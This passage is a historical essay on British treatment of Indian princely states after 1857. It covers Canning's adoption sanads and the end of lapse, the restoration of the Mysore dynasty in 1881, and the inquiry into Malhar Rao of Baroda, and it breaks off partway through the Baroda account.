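Even rulers with sons had reason to worry about lapse. The Spectator pointed out in February 1861 that every ruling house would eventually fail without adoption, so lapse had made annexation certain. If, hypothetically, one ruler in five left no son, a dynasty would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving five successions, or roughly a century.

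Evans Bell explains in *The Empire in India* that a Hindu without a son had religious reasons to adopt one even if he had plenty of male relatives. A European might have expected a cousin or nephew to inherit without being adopted. The adopted son was often one of these relatives, so refusing the adoption could shut out the whole family. Bell goes too far when he calls adoption the only way for a collateral relative to succeed, since the British had let an uncle inherit Jhansi in 1835.

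### From personal promises to a general rule

In 1858 the rulers of Patiala, Jind and Nabha petitioned the government for several favours, including the right to adopt heirs. They had just helped keep the road to Delhi open, and few princes had a better claim on British gratitude. If even they wanted the promise in writing, other princes must have felt much less safe.

Canning at first granted the right of adoption only to selected rulers. *A Study of British Relations with the Native States of India, 1858–62* records that he granted it to four rulers at a durbar in Kanpur on 4 November 1859, during a tour of northern India. He held another durbar at Agra before the end of the year. Bell quotes The Times, which named Sindhia and the rulers of Kashmir and Rewa among those who benefited and praised Canning's "qualified and exceptional recognition" of the right. But these exceptions could not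 reassure every prince, and those who had received no promise might well have wondered why.

On 30 April 1860 Canning asked London to let him extend the promise to all the ruling princes. Hindu rulers would be free to adopt heirs. Islamic law does not make an adopted child an heir, so Muslim rulers needed a different arrangement. According to The Spectator, Canning wanted to let them choose a successor from among their sons or, if they had none, from other branches of the ruling family.

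Sir Charles Wood accepted the plan that July, in a reply that The Spectator dates to the 20th and Bell to the 26th. His one change was to require primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits. The Spectator thought this made the grant much less attractive to Muslim princes. A disobedient eldest son would know that his father could not disinherit him, and he might gather a party at court or even resort to poison. The Spectator also objected that the rule could put a child on the throne when a grown man was available. The concern about poison largely reflects the paper's ideas about "Asiatic" character, but the objection about child rulers is reasonable. However, a fixed order of succession also gave brothers less to fight over, and the British would have had to settle those fights.

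Canning wanted to keep the power to take temporary charge of a badly ruled state. *The Relations of the Government of India with the Indian States, 1858-1918*, a chapter of the *Cambridge History of India*, quotes him as expecting that once the princes had their assurance, it would "be more easy than heretofore to exercise" this power. His expectation made sense. Before 1857 a prince who let British officers run his government had good reason to fear that they would never leave, but with a guarantee for his dynasty, he could expect his family to get the state back.

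Before the rebellion, the Company had tended to leave a state alone until its government was past saving and then annex it. The senior official Sir William Lee-Warner later argued in *The Native States of India* (1910) that the Company could have avoided at least some of these annexations by deposing incompetent rulers and managing their states for a time. This would have helped in Awadh but not in Satara, where the Company had no complaint about the ruler.

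### What the sanads said

Canning issued Sindhia's sanad on 11 March 1862, in his last days as Viceroy. The sanads for Hindu rulers followed a common form. Bell prints the one for the Raja of Cochin, on the south-west coast, which made four main points:

1. The Queen wanted the governments of the princes "who now govern their own territories" to continue.
2. If the Raja had no natural heir, the British would recognise and confirm a successor whom he adopted according to Hindu law and the custom of his family.
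3. The promise also covered adoptions by future rulers of the state.
4. Nothing would disturb it "so long as your House is loyal to the Crown" and faithful to its treaties, grants and engagements.

The fourth point contains the only conditions. They do not include misrule, so a ruler did not forfeit his family's right to adopt simply by governing badly. Disloyalty was more dangerous. The condition of loyalty applied to the whole "House", so a ruler's descendants could lose the throne because of his treason.

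The condition about engagements could extend far into a state's internal affairs. In May 1860 the rulers of Patiala, Jind and Nabha promised to suppress slavery, the killing of infant girls, and suttee (the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres). A ruler who tolerated any of these would be breaking an engagement and, on paper at least, putting his dynasty's guarantee at risk.

The second point protected an adoption by the ruler himself, but not one by his widow after his death. According to *The Native States of India*, a widow could adopt a son to inherit her husband's private property, but the British would choose the next ruler. The sanad would therefore not have saved Nagpur in 1853, because only the ruler's widow could still adopt.

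Muslim rulers received a vaguer promise. If a ruler had no natural heir, the British would uphold any succession that was "legitimate according to Muhammadan law". But Islamic law divides a dead man's property among several relatives, and nobody wanted to divide a state this way. Lee-Warner, writing half a century later, still treated it as an open question whether a Muslim ruler could choose freely among his sons. He thought that a ruler without sons should not pass over a near relative for a more distant one. The Viceroy would decide any dispute that the wording left open.

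### Who received one

Nobody seems to have kept an official total of these grants. *A Study of British Relations* found none and relies on Lee-Warner, who counted 160 sanads from Canning and 17 from Lord Lansdowne, the Viceroy in 1890. Sir John Lawrence issued similar grants to twelve chiefs of the Central Provinces in 1865. Even if Lee-Warner's count includes none of these twelve, the total is only 189, for nearly 700 states.

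The promise was broader than this suggests. Almost every important state received a sanad, and most of the states without one were very small. Bell says the promise was meant for every chief above the rank of jagirdar, a man who held land or its revenue by grant, usually in return for service. The line was not always obvious. The British refused a sanad to the junior branch of the Kurundwar family, in the southern Maratha country, because they did not recognise its head as a ruling chief.

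The words "who now govern their own territories" also excluded the families that had already lost their states, such as those of Satara and Nagpur, and the Maharaja of Mysore, whose state was under British administration. The titular Nawabs of the Carnatic were in much the same position as the dispossessed families. The last of them had died in 1855, and the Company had refused to let his uncle succeed to the title. In April 1862, a month after Canning issued Sindhia's sanad, Wood declined to reverse that decision.

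### The same death in 1853 and 1863

In November 1853 the raja of Jhansi adopted a boy the day before he died. Dalhousie refused to recognise the boy as ruler, and the Company annexed the state.

Suppose a raja with one of Canning's sanads had died in the same way in 1863. The British would still have had to decide whether he had a natural heir, whether he had really adopted the boy, whether the adoption followed Hindu law and family custom, and whether his house had been loyal. If the answers favoured the boy, they had promised to recognise him. They would no longer have asked whether the state was independent, tributary or their own creation, because the sanads made no such distinction, and it would not have mattered whether annexation would improve the administration.

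| British power | In 1853 | In 1863, if the ruler had a sanad |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a valid adoption by the ruler | claimed | given up while the house stayed loyal |
| Annex the state because the heir was adopted | claimed | given up on the same condition |
| Decide whether an adoption was valid | kept | kept |
| Recognise the new ruler before he could lawfully reign | kept | kept |
| Confiscate the state for rebellion | kept | kept |
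| Take temporary charge because of misrule | kept | kept |

The boy would not have become a lawful ruler until the British recognised him. In 1884 the government told one of its officials that a succession was "invalid" until the British had sanctioned it in some form. Because he was a child, the British would probably also have supervised the running of his state until he grew up. Lee-Warner lists responsibility for the state during a ruler's minority among the British powers that Gwalior's rulers had formally accepted.

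Officials did check whether adoptions were genuine. In 1869 they heard that the late chief of Shahpura, in Rajputana, had adopted Ram Singh just before he died. The ceremony had taken place in secret, and they found no adequate proof that the chief had taken part. They rejected the adoption as a title to the throne and claimed the right to choose his successor. An official could no longer use the doctrine of lapse to stop a particular boy from succeeding, but he could still question the evidence for the boy's adoption, and the state would survive even if the boy's claim failed.

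An adopted heir could also lose his place if the ruler later had a son. In January 1879 the Viceroy recognised Ranjit Singh as the adopted heir of Nawanagar, in Kathiawar. The ruler had a son, Jaswat Singh, in 1882, and the government withdrew its recognition. Jaswat Singh later died without a son. The government then accepted the old claim of Ranjit Singh, by then famous in England as the cricketer Ranjitsinhji, and made him ruler.

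The British also changed how they made money from successions. Under the Marathas, the small western state of Mandvi had paid 100,000 rupees when a new chief succeeded in 1771, 150,000 in 1776 and 60,000 about ten years later, which impoverished it. The Company charged nothing for a succession there in 1814 but took the state by lapse in 1839. Lee-Warner admits that the Company had not wanted Sir John Malcolm's scheme of fixed succession duties, because a prince who paid one might think he had bought a guarantee against lapse, and the chance of inheriting a state was worth more than the duties. Once lapse was abandoned, the government adopted a similar scheme. By Lee-Warner's time it charged nothing when a son or a properly adopted heir succeeded, and a light duty when a more distant relative did.

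### Was lapse dead?

Sir Charles Aitchison, who compiled the official collection of Indian treaties, wrote that lapse became "a dead doctrine" after Canning's announcement at Kanpur. The *Cambridge History* chapter also says the government renounced its claims under the doctrine. But *A Study of British Relations* argues that lapse was still the legal basis for dealing with adoptions in 1890, because Lansdowne could not otherwise have issued new adoption sanads that year.

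This argument has some force, because a promise to recognise adoptions means little if the government has no power to refuse them. But a ruler could also have wanted a sanad because it showed that the British regarded him as a ruling chief, the status they denied to the junior branch of Kurundwar. The grants of 1890 may have had as much to do with rank as with any danger of annexation.

A case from the following year is better evidence. The ruler of Ali Rajpur, in central India, died without a natural or adopted heir. According to *The Native States of India*, the government announced that it could treat the state as an escheat, meaning property that returns to a superior when its holder dies without an heir. It then gave the throne to the late ruler's cousin, Partab Singh, specifying that he succeeded "in virtue of his selection by the Government of India" and not because of any relationship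 to the dead man. So in 1891 the British still claimed the right Dalhousie had relied on, although they had stopped using it to annex states.

Bell had warned about this in the early 1860s. He welcomed Canning's policy but disliked how Canning and Wood presented it as a generous favour to the princes. In his view every Hindu already had the right to adopt, and no earlier overlord, Mughal or Maratha, had claimed the power to forbid it. If the British granted the right as a favour, "some future Dalhousie" could say that they had never given up the power to refuse.

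Lee-Warner took the opposite view of the law, but his account supports Bell's warning. He wrote that the sanads granted what no ruling chief could have claimed, and that any prince who accepted one admitted the Crown's right to regulate successions. The *Cambridge History* chapter calls his book an admirable statement of the government's position around 1900, so other officials probably held similar views.

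Bell seems right that the sanads left the legal claim in place. It is less clear that the princes would have been safer if the British had acknowledged adoption as a right. Sir George Clerk read the raja of Satara's treaty as giving him such a right, but Dalhousie read it differently. Canning's sanads were at least much harder to misread, because they mentioned adoption expressly. Canning had also given them to so many rulers that breaking one would have alarmed all the others.

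### The Spectator's prediction

The Spectator called its article of February 1861 "The Golden Bull of India", after the charter of 1356 in which the Holy Roman Emperor confirmed the privileges of the leading German princes. The comparison is a little odd, because those princes grew more independent of the emperor and The Spectator expected the Indian princes to become less independent. It thought Canning had taken away what was left of their independence before guaranteeing their rights as "Barons of the Empire". He had openly called them feudatories, or vassals, and had made even the proudest of them walk backwards from his chair.

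The Spectator ended the article by offering some comfort to readers who regretted that Dalhousie had not finished his work. It predicted that annexation would return, but as an annexation "not of lands but powers". The princes could no longer make war or peace, were quickly losing the right to make their own trade laws, and would soon have to stop putting people to death without trial. Residents would enforce codes of law in the states, English settlers would watch for oppression, and the princes would "subside painlessly into Peers".

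The *Cambridge History* chapter finds that British control did grow closer over the next half-century, and explains this better than the Spectator, whose main reason was the assertion that civilisation "does not stop for protocols". Once the princes knew that their states would last, they had a strong reason to put up with broad British readings of their treaties. A ruler could give way to the Resident over a law court or a railway and still expect his son, natural or adopted, to succeed him.

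The British also had a new reason to press him. Dalhousie could put up with a badly governed state in the hope that it would lapse, but his successors had promised to keep such states indefinitely and to protect their rulers. Lord Elgin, who followed Canning as Viceroy in 1862, warned that if the British respected "the right of the chiefs to do wrong" and also crushed every revolt by their subjects, they might be driven back to annexation, "the very bug-bear from which we are seeking to escape".

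## Restoring a ruling family: Mysore from 1831 to 1881

The British could keep their promises to most princes by leaving them on their thrones, but in Mysore they had to give a state back. British officials had governed this large southern state since 1831, and it brought in about £1 million a year. Its Maharaja had no biological son, and several Governors-General held that his family's rights would end with his death. In 1881 the British nevertheless handed Mysore to his adopted son, though on stricter terms than the family had ever had.

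### The treaties of 1799 and the takeover of 1831

In 1799 the East India Company and the Nizam of Hyderabad defeated Tipu Sultan, whose father had seized power from Mysore's Hindu dynasty, the Wodeyars. Lord Wellesley settled the conquest with two treaties. In the Partition Treaty, the Company and the Nizam each took a share of the land and set aside the rest as a separate state for Krishnaraja Wodeyar, a small boy. In the Subsidiary Treaty, Krishnaraja's side agreed to pay 2.45 million rupees a year for British protection and to take British advice. The Company could take over the administration if it feared it would not be paid. The historian James Mill later called the boy "a species of screen" that hid how much the British had gained.

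According to Sir Henry Rawlinson, who took up his cause in the Commons, Krishnaraja grew up weak and dissipated, though neither cruel nor greedy. In 1831 Lord William Bentinck, the Governor-General, decided that Krishnaraja was unfit to rule. The National Archives in London record that Bentinck's government put two Commissioners in charge and replaced them in 1834 with one, Mark Cubbon. Rawlinson told MPs that the subsidy had never been in arrears, and that the treaty let the Company hold only enough land to cover a shortfall. Other MPs thought the treaty also allowed the Company to step in against misrule.

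Cubbon governed for more than twenty-five years, mainly through Indian officials. The Company's Directors had repeatedly told the government in Calcutta not to introduce a system that an Indian government could not later run. But in 1862, after Cubbon had left, the British reorganised Mysore on the model of their own provinces. Lord William Hay, an MP who had studied the case closely, said that the yearly salary bill for Europeans there rose from about £18,000 to about £80,000. European coffee planters had also bought land. As British rule went on, more people therefore had reasons to want it to continue.

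Krishnaraja asked successive Governors-General to give him back his government, and all refused. He supported the British in 1857, but Lord Canning left him out of the adoption grants of 1862 because he did not govern his own territory. Canning hoped that Krishnaraja would leave Mysore to the British in his will. Instead, in 1865, Krishnaraja adopted a two-year-old relative, Chamarajendra.

Sir John Lawrence, by then Viceroy, refused to accept the boy as heir to the state, and Sir Charles Wood, the Secretary of State, upheld the refusal. Three members of the Council of India dissented, including Sir George Clerk, who had tried to save Satara in 1848. Evans Bell, who campaigned against annexation, attacked the official papers in a pamphlet, *Remarks on the Mysore Blue-Book* (1866). He quoted Jeremy Bentham's maxim that "bad faith is always bad policy" on the title page.

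### A life interest or a dynasty?

The legal dispute was about whether the treaties of 1799 had restored Krishnaraja's dynasty or given him only a life interest, which he could not pass on. If he had only a life interest, the validity of his adoption of Chamarajendra did not matter, because even a natural son would have had no claim.

Lord Cranborne, who became Secretary of State in 1866 and later prime minister as Lord Salisbury, argued in the Commons on 22 February 1867 that Krishnaraja held Mysore only for life. Hansard reports that he pointed to three articles of the Partition Treaty that gave land or a fortress to the Company or the Nizam "for ever", while the article on Mysore said nothing about perpetuity or inheritance. He had gone through seven volumes of Indian treaties and found that grants of territory usually included such words. He admitted that some treaties with well-known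 reigning houses left them out, but said those houses had held their thrones before the British came, whereas Krishnaraja owed his throne to the British and so had only what they had given him.

Hay presented new evidence when the Commons debated Mysore again on 24 May. He had found drafts of both treaties among Wellesley's papers in the British Museum. One draft of the Partition Treaty gave the land to the new ruler "and his heirs for ever". Someone had struck out those words and written in the margin that they were "unnecessary and dangerous", and Wellesley had initialled a note on the fair copy approving the clause without them. The words "their heirs and successors" had also been removed from the draft Subsidiary Treaty, which kept only the promise that it would last as long as the sun and moon. Hay thought this phrase meant about as much as "your humble and obedient servant" at the end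 of a letter. He also quoted an 1801 letter in which Wellesley's brother Henry wrote that the British could change Mysore's form of government when Krishnaraja died.

Defenders of the dynasty had several answers, which Hansard also reports:

- Rawlinson said that a king for life was unknown in India. Once the British had put Krishnaraja on a throne, he had a sovereign's ordinary right to leave it to an heir. Wellesley himself had written of restoring the dynasty.
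- Sir Stafford Northcote, who had replaced Cranborne by the time of the May debate, thought that Wellesley had cut the references to heirs to show that the new state depended on the British. Calling the boy an heir might also have let his family's creditors pursue him.
- Canning and Dalhousie had both expected Krishnaraja to leave Mysore to the British in his will. A man with only a life interest has nothing to leave.
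- If the grant did end with Krishnaraja's death, the land might return to both of the powers that had made it. The Nizam could then claim a share.

Hay believed in the life interest but took the point about the Nizam seriously. He had found another marginal note in the drafts, which said that land the Marathas had refused would naturally go back to the Company and the Nizam. Wellesley had agreed with the note. Cranborne dismissed the Nizam's claim as a technicality and said that no British government would enlarge Hyderabad anyway.

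Hay's drafts are good evidence that Wellesley avoided promising Mysore to Krishnaraja's heirs, but weaker evidence that he meant the British to take it. Henry Wellesley's letter suggests that he wanted to leave the question open, and Hay described the settlement as an experiment.

Cranborne's comparison with Satara is also weaker than he thought. He pointed out that the treaty with Satara, another state the British had carved out of a conquest, contained words of perpetuity, unlike Mysore's. But the Company had annexed Satara despite those words, and the British had read both treaties in whichever way gave them the land. If the words did not protect an adopted heir in Satara, their absence could hardly be decisive in Mysore.

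P. B. Smollett, an MP who had served in India, complained that the government was judging its own case. He wanted an impartial court to interpret the treaty, but none existed.

### The case for giving Mysore back

Cranborne told the Commons in February that, on his strict reading of the law, Krishnaraja's rights would die with him. But he promised that Mysore would remain a state rather than be annexed. Rawlinson had just called the states a "safety-valve" for Indian energy that could find no employment under British rule and became dangerous when idle. Disraeli had used the same phrase about soldiers in 1857, but Rawlinson applied it to civilians too.

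Cranborne preferred to talk about the outlet the states gave capable Indians, rather than about danger. He did not expect to employ many Indians in high office in British India, and he thought it would be "a very great evil" if such men had no chance to govern anywhere. He also thought a well-governed state would raise Indians' respect for themselves. He admitted that the wishes of several princes had influenced the government, but denied that it was acting out of fear.

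This argument depended on the British refusing to appoint more Indians to senior posts in British India, since doing so would have reduced their need for Mysore as an outlet. Hay thought Indians disliked annexation more because British officials then took all the good jobs than because it removed princes. He therefore wanted the British to begin replacing Europeans in Mysore with Indians at once, as well as educate the boy.

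Cranborne would not promise Chamarajendra the throne. He wanted to wait until the boy was about twenty, see what kind of man he had become, and then decide how much power to give him and over how much of Mysore. He also said that the welfare of India's people must override any treaty, but conceded that a paramount power would be tempted to use this principle for its own benefit.

Cranborne soon resigned over the government's plan to extend the vote in Britain, and Northcote inherited the case. On 16 April 1867 Northcote sent Lawrence a despatch recognising the boy as Krishnaraja's successor. Ten of the fourteen members of the Council of India opposed it, but they could veto only spending. Critics outside Parliament objected that so new a minister had overruled his Council. Rawlinson answered them in the May debate, saying that most of the Council's political committee had supported Northcote,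 as had all but one of the members who had served at a prince's court. The exception, Henry Prinsep, had advised Bentinck to take over Mysore. Later in the debate Samuel Laing, Canning's former finance minister, complained that a newcomer to Indian affairs had overturned the opinion of nearly every authority on the subject within a fortnight of taking office.

Northcote declined to rule on the treaty and gave two practical reasons for his decision. One was that he wanted to be able to take over other badly run states temporarily, and Indians would accept this only if they believed that the British would leave. If Britain turned its management of Mysore into ownership, people would assume that it meant to annex any state it entered, "only doing by two steps what might as well be done by one". Canning's grants to the princes had rested on similar reasoning, and in Mysore the British could prove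 that they did not intend to annex the states.

Northcote's other reason was that Cranborne's delay would do harm. Lewin Bowring, the Commissioner, had warned that if he told people to wait and see, they would think the British were waiting for a convenient moment to annex. The boy would grow up "not as an expectant king, but as a pretender". Northcote wanted to use the years before the boy came of age to prepare both him and the system he would rule under.

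Laing also repeated, in effect, Munro's warning of 1817 that Britain would share the blame for whatever the new ruler did, because British troops would protect him from revolt and palace murder. Northcote answered that the ruler would have something else to fear, because the British could take the administration away from him. This was a fair answer only if they were prepared to do so before the misrule became as bad as it had been in Awadh.

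### Lawrence asks his officials

Cranborne had also told the Commons in May 1867 that British government in India had serious faults. He mentioned the recent famine in Orissa, on the east coast, and blamed routine, excessive centralisation and fear of responsibility for making such disasters worse. He repeated Clerk's story about Kathiawar, where British and princely land lay so close together that a villager could change governments by crossing a hedge. Clerk had often heard of people moving into the princes' territory but never into British territory.

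Lawrence responded with a confidential circular asking senior officials to compare British and princely rule. According to Hansard, he told them that Cranborne had doubted whether Indians thought British administration any better than that of the states. Lawrence added that the people were "incontestably" more prosperous under the British, and happier too, if only they knew it, and he suggested that his officials prove this with statistics. Cranborne said he had argued only that princely rule suited its subjects in ways the British found hard to appreciate.

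This was a poor way to find out what Indians preferred. Lawrence asked British officials to judge their own work after telling them which answer he expected. The comparison was also muddled, as Hay pointed out in the Commons in March 1868. Travancore and Patiala were the usual examples of good princely government, but a British Resident had reformed Travancore and British officers had long guided Patiala, so neither state could show how princes would govern alone. Henry Fawcett, an economist and MP, observed that statistics might show that Indians had become richer, but not that they were happier.

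Some officials disagreed with Lawrence anyway, and their answers deserve more weight because they had little to gain from them. Lieutenant-Colonel Clark reported from Mysore that its people generally believed they would be happier under an Indian ruler, and that this feeling had grown in recent years. He thought they were wrong, but he wrote that they disliked the new British courts and saw the British as "exacting and unsympathizing masters". This was one official's impression, but he could see the reorganised administration at first hand and had a strong incentive to report that it was popular.

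Sir Robert Montgomery, who had helped to restore Awadh's talukdars, complained that the British were imposing rigid regulations on provinces that had done better without them. Hay gave MPs the example of new sanitary rules that ordered villagers to cut back trees near their houses, though many of these trees were sacred.

Smollett told Northcote to throw the papers in the waste-paper basket. He suspected that Lawrence wanted to use them to argue for reversing the decision on Mysore, where the planters were complaining that their land had become hard to sell. Fawcett admired the officials' candour and thought that Lawrence had acted from good motives. Cranborne concluded that the British had surrounded their despotism with so many checks that officials spent their days filling in returns and had no time to meet the people they governed. The debate did not change Northcote's policy.

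### Bringing up the heir

Krishnaraja died at the end of March 1868. Bowring proclaimed Chamarajendra his successor but hesitated to seat him on the throne, and Lawrence's government agreed that a formal installation would be premature. *Modern Mysore* (Shama Rao, 1936), a history by a retired Mysore official, describes the alarm this caused. The Maharaja traditionally appeared on his throne during the Dasara festival, which was approaching, and Krishnaraja's widows pressed for an answer. London consented, and people handed out sugar in the streets of Mysore when they heard. On 23 September Bowring and another British officer took Chamarajendra, who was five, by the hands and seated him on the throne.

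British officers supervised his education for the next twelve years, as they did for many other young princes. The House of Commons' *East India (Mysore Government)*, a collection of official letters printed in 1878, lists his successive guardians and tutors. It also records that London refused twice, in 1868 and 1876, to let officials move the boy from Mysore, the dynasty's capital, to Bangalore, the centre of British administration.

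James Gordon, the young Maharaja's guardian from 1877, became Chief Commissioner the next year and trained him to govern while still running the government himself. Gordon took him on long tours in 1879 and 1880 to inspect schools, roads, bridges and reservoirs, and crowds turned out to greet him. A tutor then taught him constitutional history and some political economy.

Meanwhile, a famine began in Mysore in 1876 after the rains failed. Gordon thought that 700,000 people had died or emigrated. The Famine Commissioner put the figure at 1,050,000, about a fifth of the population in 1871. The state lost its cash surplus and ended up owing the government of India 8 million rupees. Because the famine happened under British administration, it weakened any claim that Mysore's people needed the British to stay and protect them.

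### The Instrument of Transfer

Lord Lytton's government set out its plan for Mysore in May 1879. Lytton accepted much of Laing's objection. He wrote that princes no longer had to fear conquest or annexation, and that this had made some of them and their ministers careless. He proposed limiting a ruler's personal power in advance and in public, so that the British would not have to keep intervening later. He hoped Mysore would be a model for other states.

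The Maharaja would govern through a Dewan, or chief minister, and a small council. The councillors could advise him and put their views on record, but every order had to go out in his name. A Conservative Secretary of State in London approved the plan, and a Liberal one approved the final document, the Instrument of Transfer.

| Subject | Terms in 1881 |
|---|---|
| Earlier treaties | The Instrument replaced all of them. |
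| Succession | The throne was hereditary and could pass to an adopted heir. The British could pass over an obviously unfit heir and choose between rival claimants. No succession was valid until they recognised it, and their decision was final. |
| Subsidy | It rose from 2.45 million to 3.5 million rupees a year, but the British postponed the increase for five years. |
| Fortresses | The Maharaja could not repair them freely. |
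| British land | The British could keep or set up military stations wherever they thought necessary. They kept control of their station at Bangalore. |
| Seringapatam | The British gave the island, Tipu's old capital, to Mysore and gave up its rent of 50,000 rupees a year. |
| Foreign relations | The Maharaja could deal with other states only through the government of India. |
| Europeans | He needed British approval to employ them, and only the British could try European British subjects. |
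| Railways and telegraphs | The British could run them and take jurisdiction over railway land. |
| Laws and administration | He could not change existing laws, or make any important change in the administration, without British consent. |
| Land titles and land revenue | He could not override the titles and settlements that the British had made. |
| Internal affairs | The Governor-General had very wide powers to intervene. |
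| Taking the state back | The British could resume possession of Mysore in certain circumstances. |

The increase in the subsidy came from an old military duty. The 1799 treaty had required Mysore to help pay for British wars. According to an MP's 1890 speech in Hansard, the Company replaced this in 1807 with an obligation to keep 4,000 horsemen ready to serve with its armies. By 1880 Mysore kept only about 1,000. The British now charged it 1.05 million rupees a year for the other 3,000, although they thought it very unlikely they would ever have called for them. The full subsidy equalled more than a third of the state's spending in 1881. The British removed the extra charge in the late 1920s, while Lord Irwin was Viceroy.

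On 25 March 1881 the Governor of Madras handed the document to Chamarajendra, who was eighteen, and told him that the Queen was giving "a further practical proof" of her wish to abide by her proclamation of 1858. The Maharaja appointed C. V. Rangacharlu, an experienced Indian official, as Dewan and borrowed a British judge to head his highest court. Gordon stayed on as Resident.

### What the Maharaja got back

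The restoration gave Chamarajendra considerable power. He chose his ministers, presided over the government and spent Mysore's revenue in Mysore. His household received 1 million rupees a year at first and 1.3 million later. Indians held most of the senior posts. His government also had some room to experiment. Gordon had proposed an assembly of leading citizens to discuss laws and taxes, but Lytton's government had rejected it as premature because nobody had tried one in British India. Five months after the transfer, with Gordon's encouragement, Chamarajendra created a Representative Assembly of landholders and merchants to hear what his government was doing and tell it what people thought.

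Chamarajendra did not recover the freedom that Krishnaraja had enjoyed before 1831. He needed permission to change even an ordinary law. Krishnaraja had not needed such permission, although Wellesley's treaty had obliged him to take advice and risk a takeover. Chamarajendra remained sovereign in name over the station at Bangalore, but British officials governed it under British rules. Hansard (1935) records that his son was still trying to get the station back in 1923, when he appealed personally to the Viceroy.

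The family also did not win its legal argument. Lytton's government called the Instrument "in some sense the title-deed of the family" and based the family's rights on a new British grant, not on the treaties of 1799. The British could therefore restore the dynasty without admitting that they had ever been bound to do so. This suited people like Hay, who had wanted Britain to treat the old treaty as a life grant so that it could write better terms for the next ruler.

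In 1913 Lord Hardinge, the Viceroy, replaced the Instrument with a treaty at the request of Chamarajendra's son, Krishnaraja Wodeyar IV. Shama Rao finds the terms much the same but notes some real changes. Both sides now signed as parties to an agreement. The new treaty dropped the article on taking the state back, narrowed the Governor-General's power to intervene, and restricted fortress repairs only if they had a military purpose. A file title at the British Library shows that Article 18 of the new treaty still restricted Mysore's legislation, and the British did not give up this control until the 1930s.

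In 1881 the British restored Mysore's ruling dynasty but only delegated the government to it. Chamarajendra needed British consent to amend his laws and held Mysore on conditions that the British alone could interpret, limits that a restored sovereign would not normally face. But he was more than a British official, because his office was hereditary, the revenue was his state's, and the British could not transfer him to another post or retire him at sixty. The treaty of 1913 moved Mysore somewhat closer to restoration by removing the express threat to take it back.

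The British also lost less by the transfer than the size of Mysore suggests. Its surplus revenue had stayed in its own treasury throughout the fifty years of British administration, so handing over the state took no income from British India, and the new subsidy was likely to add some. They gave up a number of well-paid posts for Europeans and the chance to annex Mysore later, as Dalhousie had annexed Nagpur.

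## Removing a ruler and keeping the state: Baroda in 1875 and Manipur in 1891

Deposition removes a ruler but leaves his state under another, usually a relative, whereas annexation ends the state. The British had deposed princes before 1857, at Satara in 1839 and Nabha in 1846, but they could still annex a badly governed state, as they did Awadh. After Canning's guarantees, deposition became the heaviest penalty the British would normally impose for misrule.

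The British could now depose a bad ruler without taking the state from his family, so his relatives had less reason to stand by him. Other princes also had less to fear, because removing one man did not threaten every dynasty as annexation did. As Canning had expected, the British could also step in earlier without seeming to want the land.

The Spectator's *The Latest Indian News* argued that the guarantees made such intervention unavoidable. Because British troops protected the princes from revolt, the British had to give the princes' subjects the justice that "the fear of rebellion would otherwise have secured". But it added that if the British warned a prince that he might lose his throne, his officials would stop obeying him and start courting his likely successor. If they gave no warning, they would be condemning him unheard. The British gave a warning in Baroda and none in Manipur,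 and ran into serious trouble both times.

### Baroda and the first commission

Baroda was a rich Maratha state in Gujarat whose territory was scattered among British districts. Its ruler was called the Gaekwar. Malhar Rao became Gaekwar in 1870 when his brother Khande Rao died. Khande Rao had kept him confined on suspicion of plotting to murder him in 1863. In 1872 Khande Rao's former minister died in one of Malhar Rao's prisons, and most people assumed he had been poisoned.

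In 1873 the government of Bombay, which then supervised Baroda, asked for permission to intervene. Lord Northbrook, the Viceroy, appointed a commission under Sir Richard Meade, with two Bombay officials and a former prime minister of Jaipur. Malhar Rao protested that his relations with the British did not warrant an inquiry. According to the Indian States Committee, Northbrook replied that the treaties did allow it, and that in any case he would not use British troops to "protect any one in a course of wrong-doing". He accepted that the British were partly responsible for misrule by any government they upheld, as Samuel Laing had argued about Mysore.

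The commission reported in February 1874. Northbrook's *Minute by His Excellency the Viceroy*, which he wrote in 1875 to defend his handling of the case, summarises its findings. Malhar Rao had dismissed many of his nobles and their horsemen, taken back hereditary grants, mistreated bankers and his brother's dependants, and let his servants seize women for forced work in the palace. His government sold appointments, and his officials sometimes ill-treated prisoners to make them confess.

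Neither the commission nor the Bombay government recommended deposing Malhar Rao. *The Baroda Crisis of 1873–77* (1968) mentions a group of radicals on Bombay's council who wanted to replace him with a written constitution and the rule of law, but the Governor rejected the idea. On 25 July 1874 Northbrook gave Malhar Rao until 31 December 1875 to reform his government and warned that he would otherwise lose his throne.

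### The attempt on Colonel Phayre

The Resident at Baroda, Colonel Robert Phayre, was on bad terms with Malhar Rao, and Northbrook came to treat Phayre's reports with caution. In early November 1874 the government arranged to replace him with Sir Lewis Pelly, a more senior officer. Before Pelly arrived, Phayre reported that someone had put poison in his sherbet.

Pelly reached Baroda on 4 December. He found the peasants desperate under the land tax and the nobles close to revolt, but he believed Malhar Rao's promises to reform. Then Pelly and the head of the Bombay police found evidence that Malhar Rao had ordered the poisoning. In January 1875 Northbrook sent in troops, arrested Malhar Rao and took over the government of Baroda. Northbrook admitted that he had not acted on "considerations of law" and called Malhar Rao's suspension "an act of State, carried out by the Paramount Power".

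Northbrook then chose a public inquiry because a private one would have looked suspicious. The Spectator could cite only one precedent for such a trial, that of the last emperor at Delhi. Sir Richard Couch, the Chief Justice of Bengal, presided, and Meade and another British official served with him. Northbrook also appointed three Indians: Maharaja Sindhia of Gwalior, the Maharaja of Jaipur, and Sir Dinkar Rao, who had been Sindhia's minister in 1857. Holkar of Indore approved of the inquiry but asked to be excused from serving.

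The six members split evenly, and according to the account that reached The Spectator, the three British members thought Malhar Rao guilty and the three Indian members thought him innocent. The magazine said it had never read worse evidence. It argued that the Gaekwar, "guilty or innocent", must have his throne back, because the government had offered him a trial, he had submitted to it, and there could be no sentence without a verdict. It expected Gujarat to suffer under him, but thought India would suffer more if the princes came to believe that a charge against one of them amounted to a conviction.

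Northbrook replied that the commission's members were to hear the evidence and give their opinions, never to act as a court, and that the Government of India would then decide for itself. He would not have followed even a unanimous commission if he had thought the evidence too weak. The members of his council read the reports and all agreed that the charge was true.

This was consistent with the commissioners' published instructions, but it did not answer The Spectator's objection. The government had made the accusation and would now decide the case against the opinion of half the commissioners it had appointed. Northbrook had invited Indian princes so that the inquiry would "command complete confidence", and overruling them was likely to undermine that confidence.

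### Deposed on other grounds

Northbrook telegraphed London to recommend deposing Malhar Rao. The Secretary of State was now Lord Salisbury, who had taken part in the Mysore debates as Lord Cranborne. The cabinet agreed to the deposition but ordered Northbrook not to base it on the poisoning inquiry.

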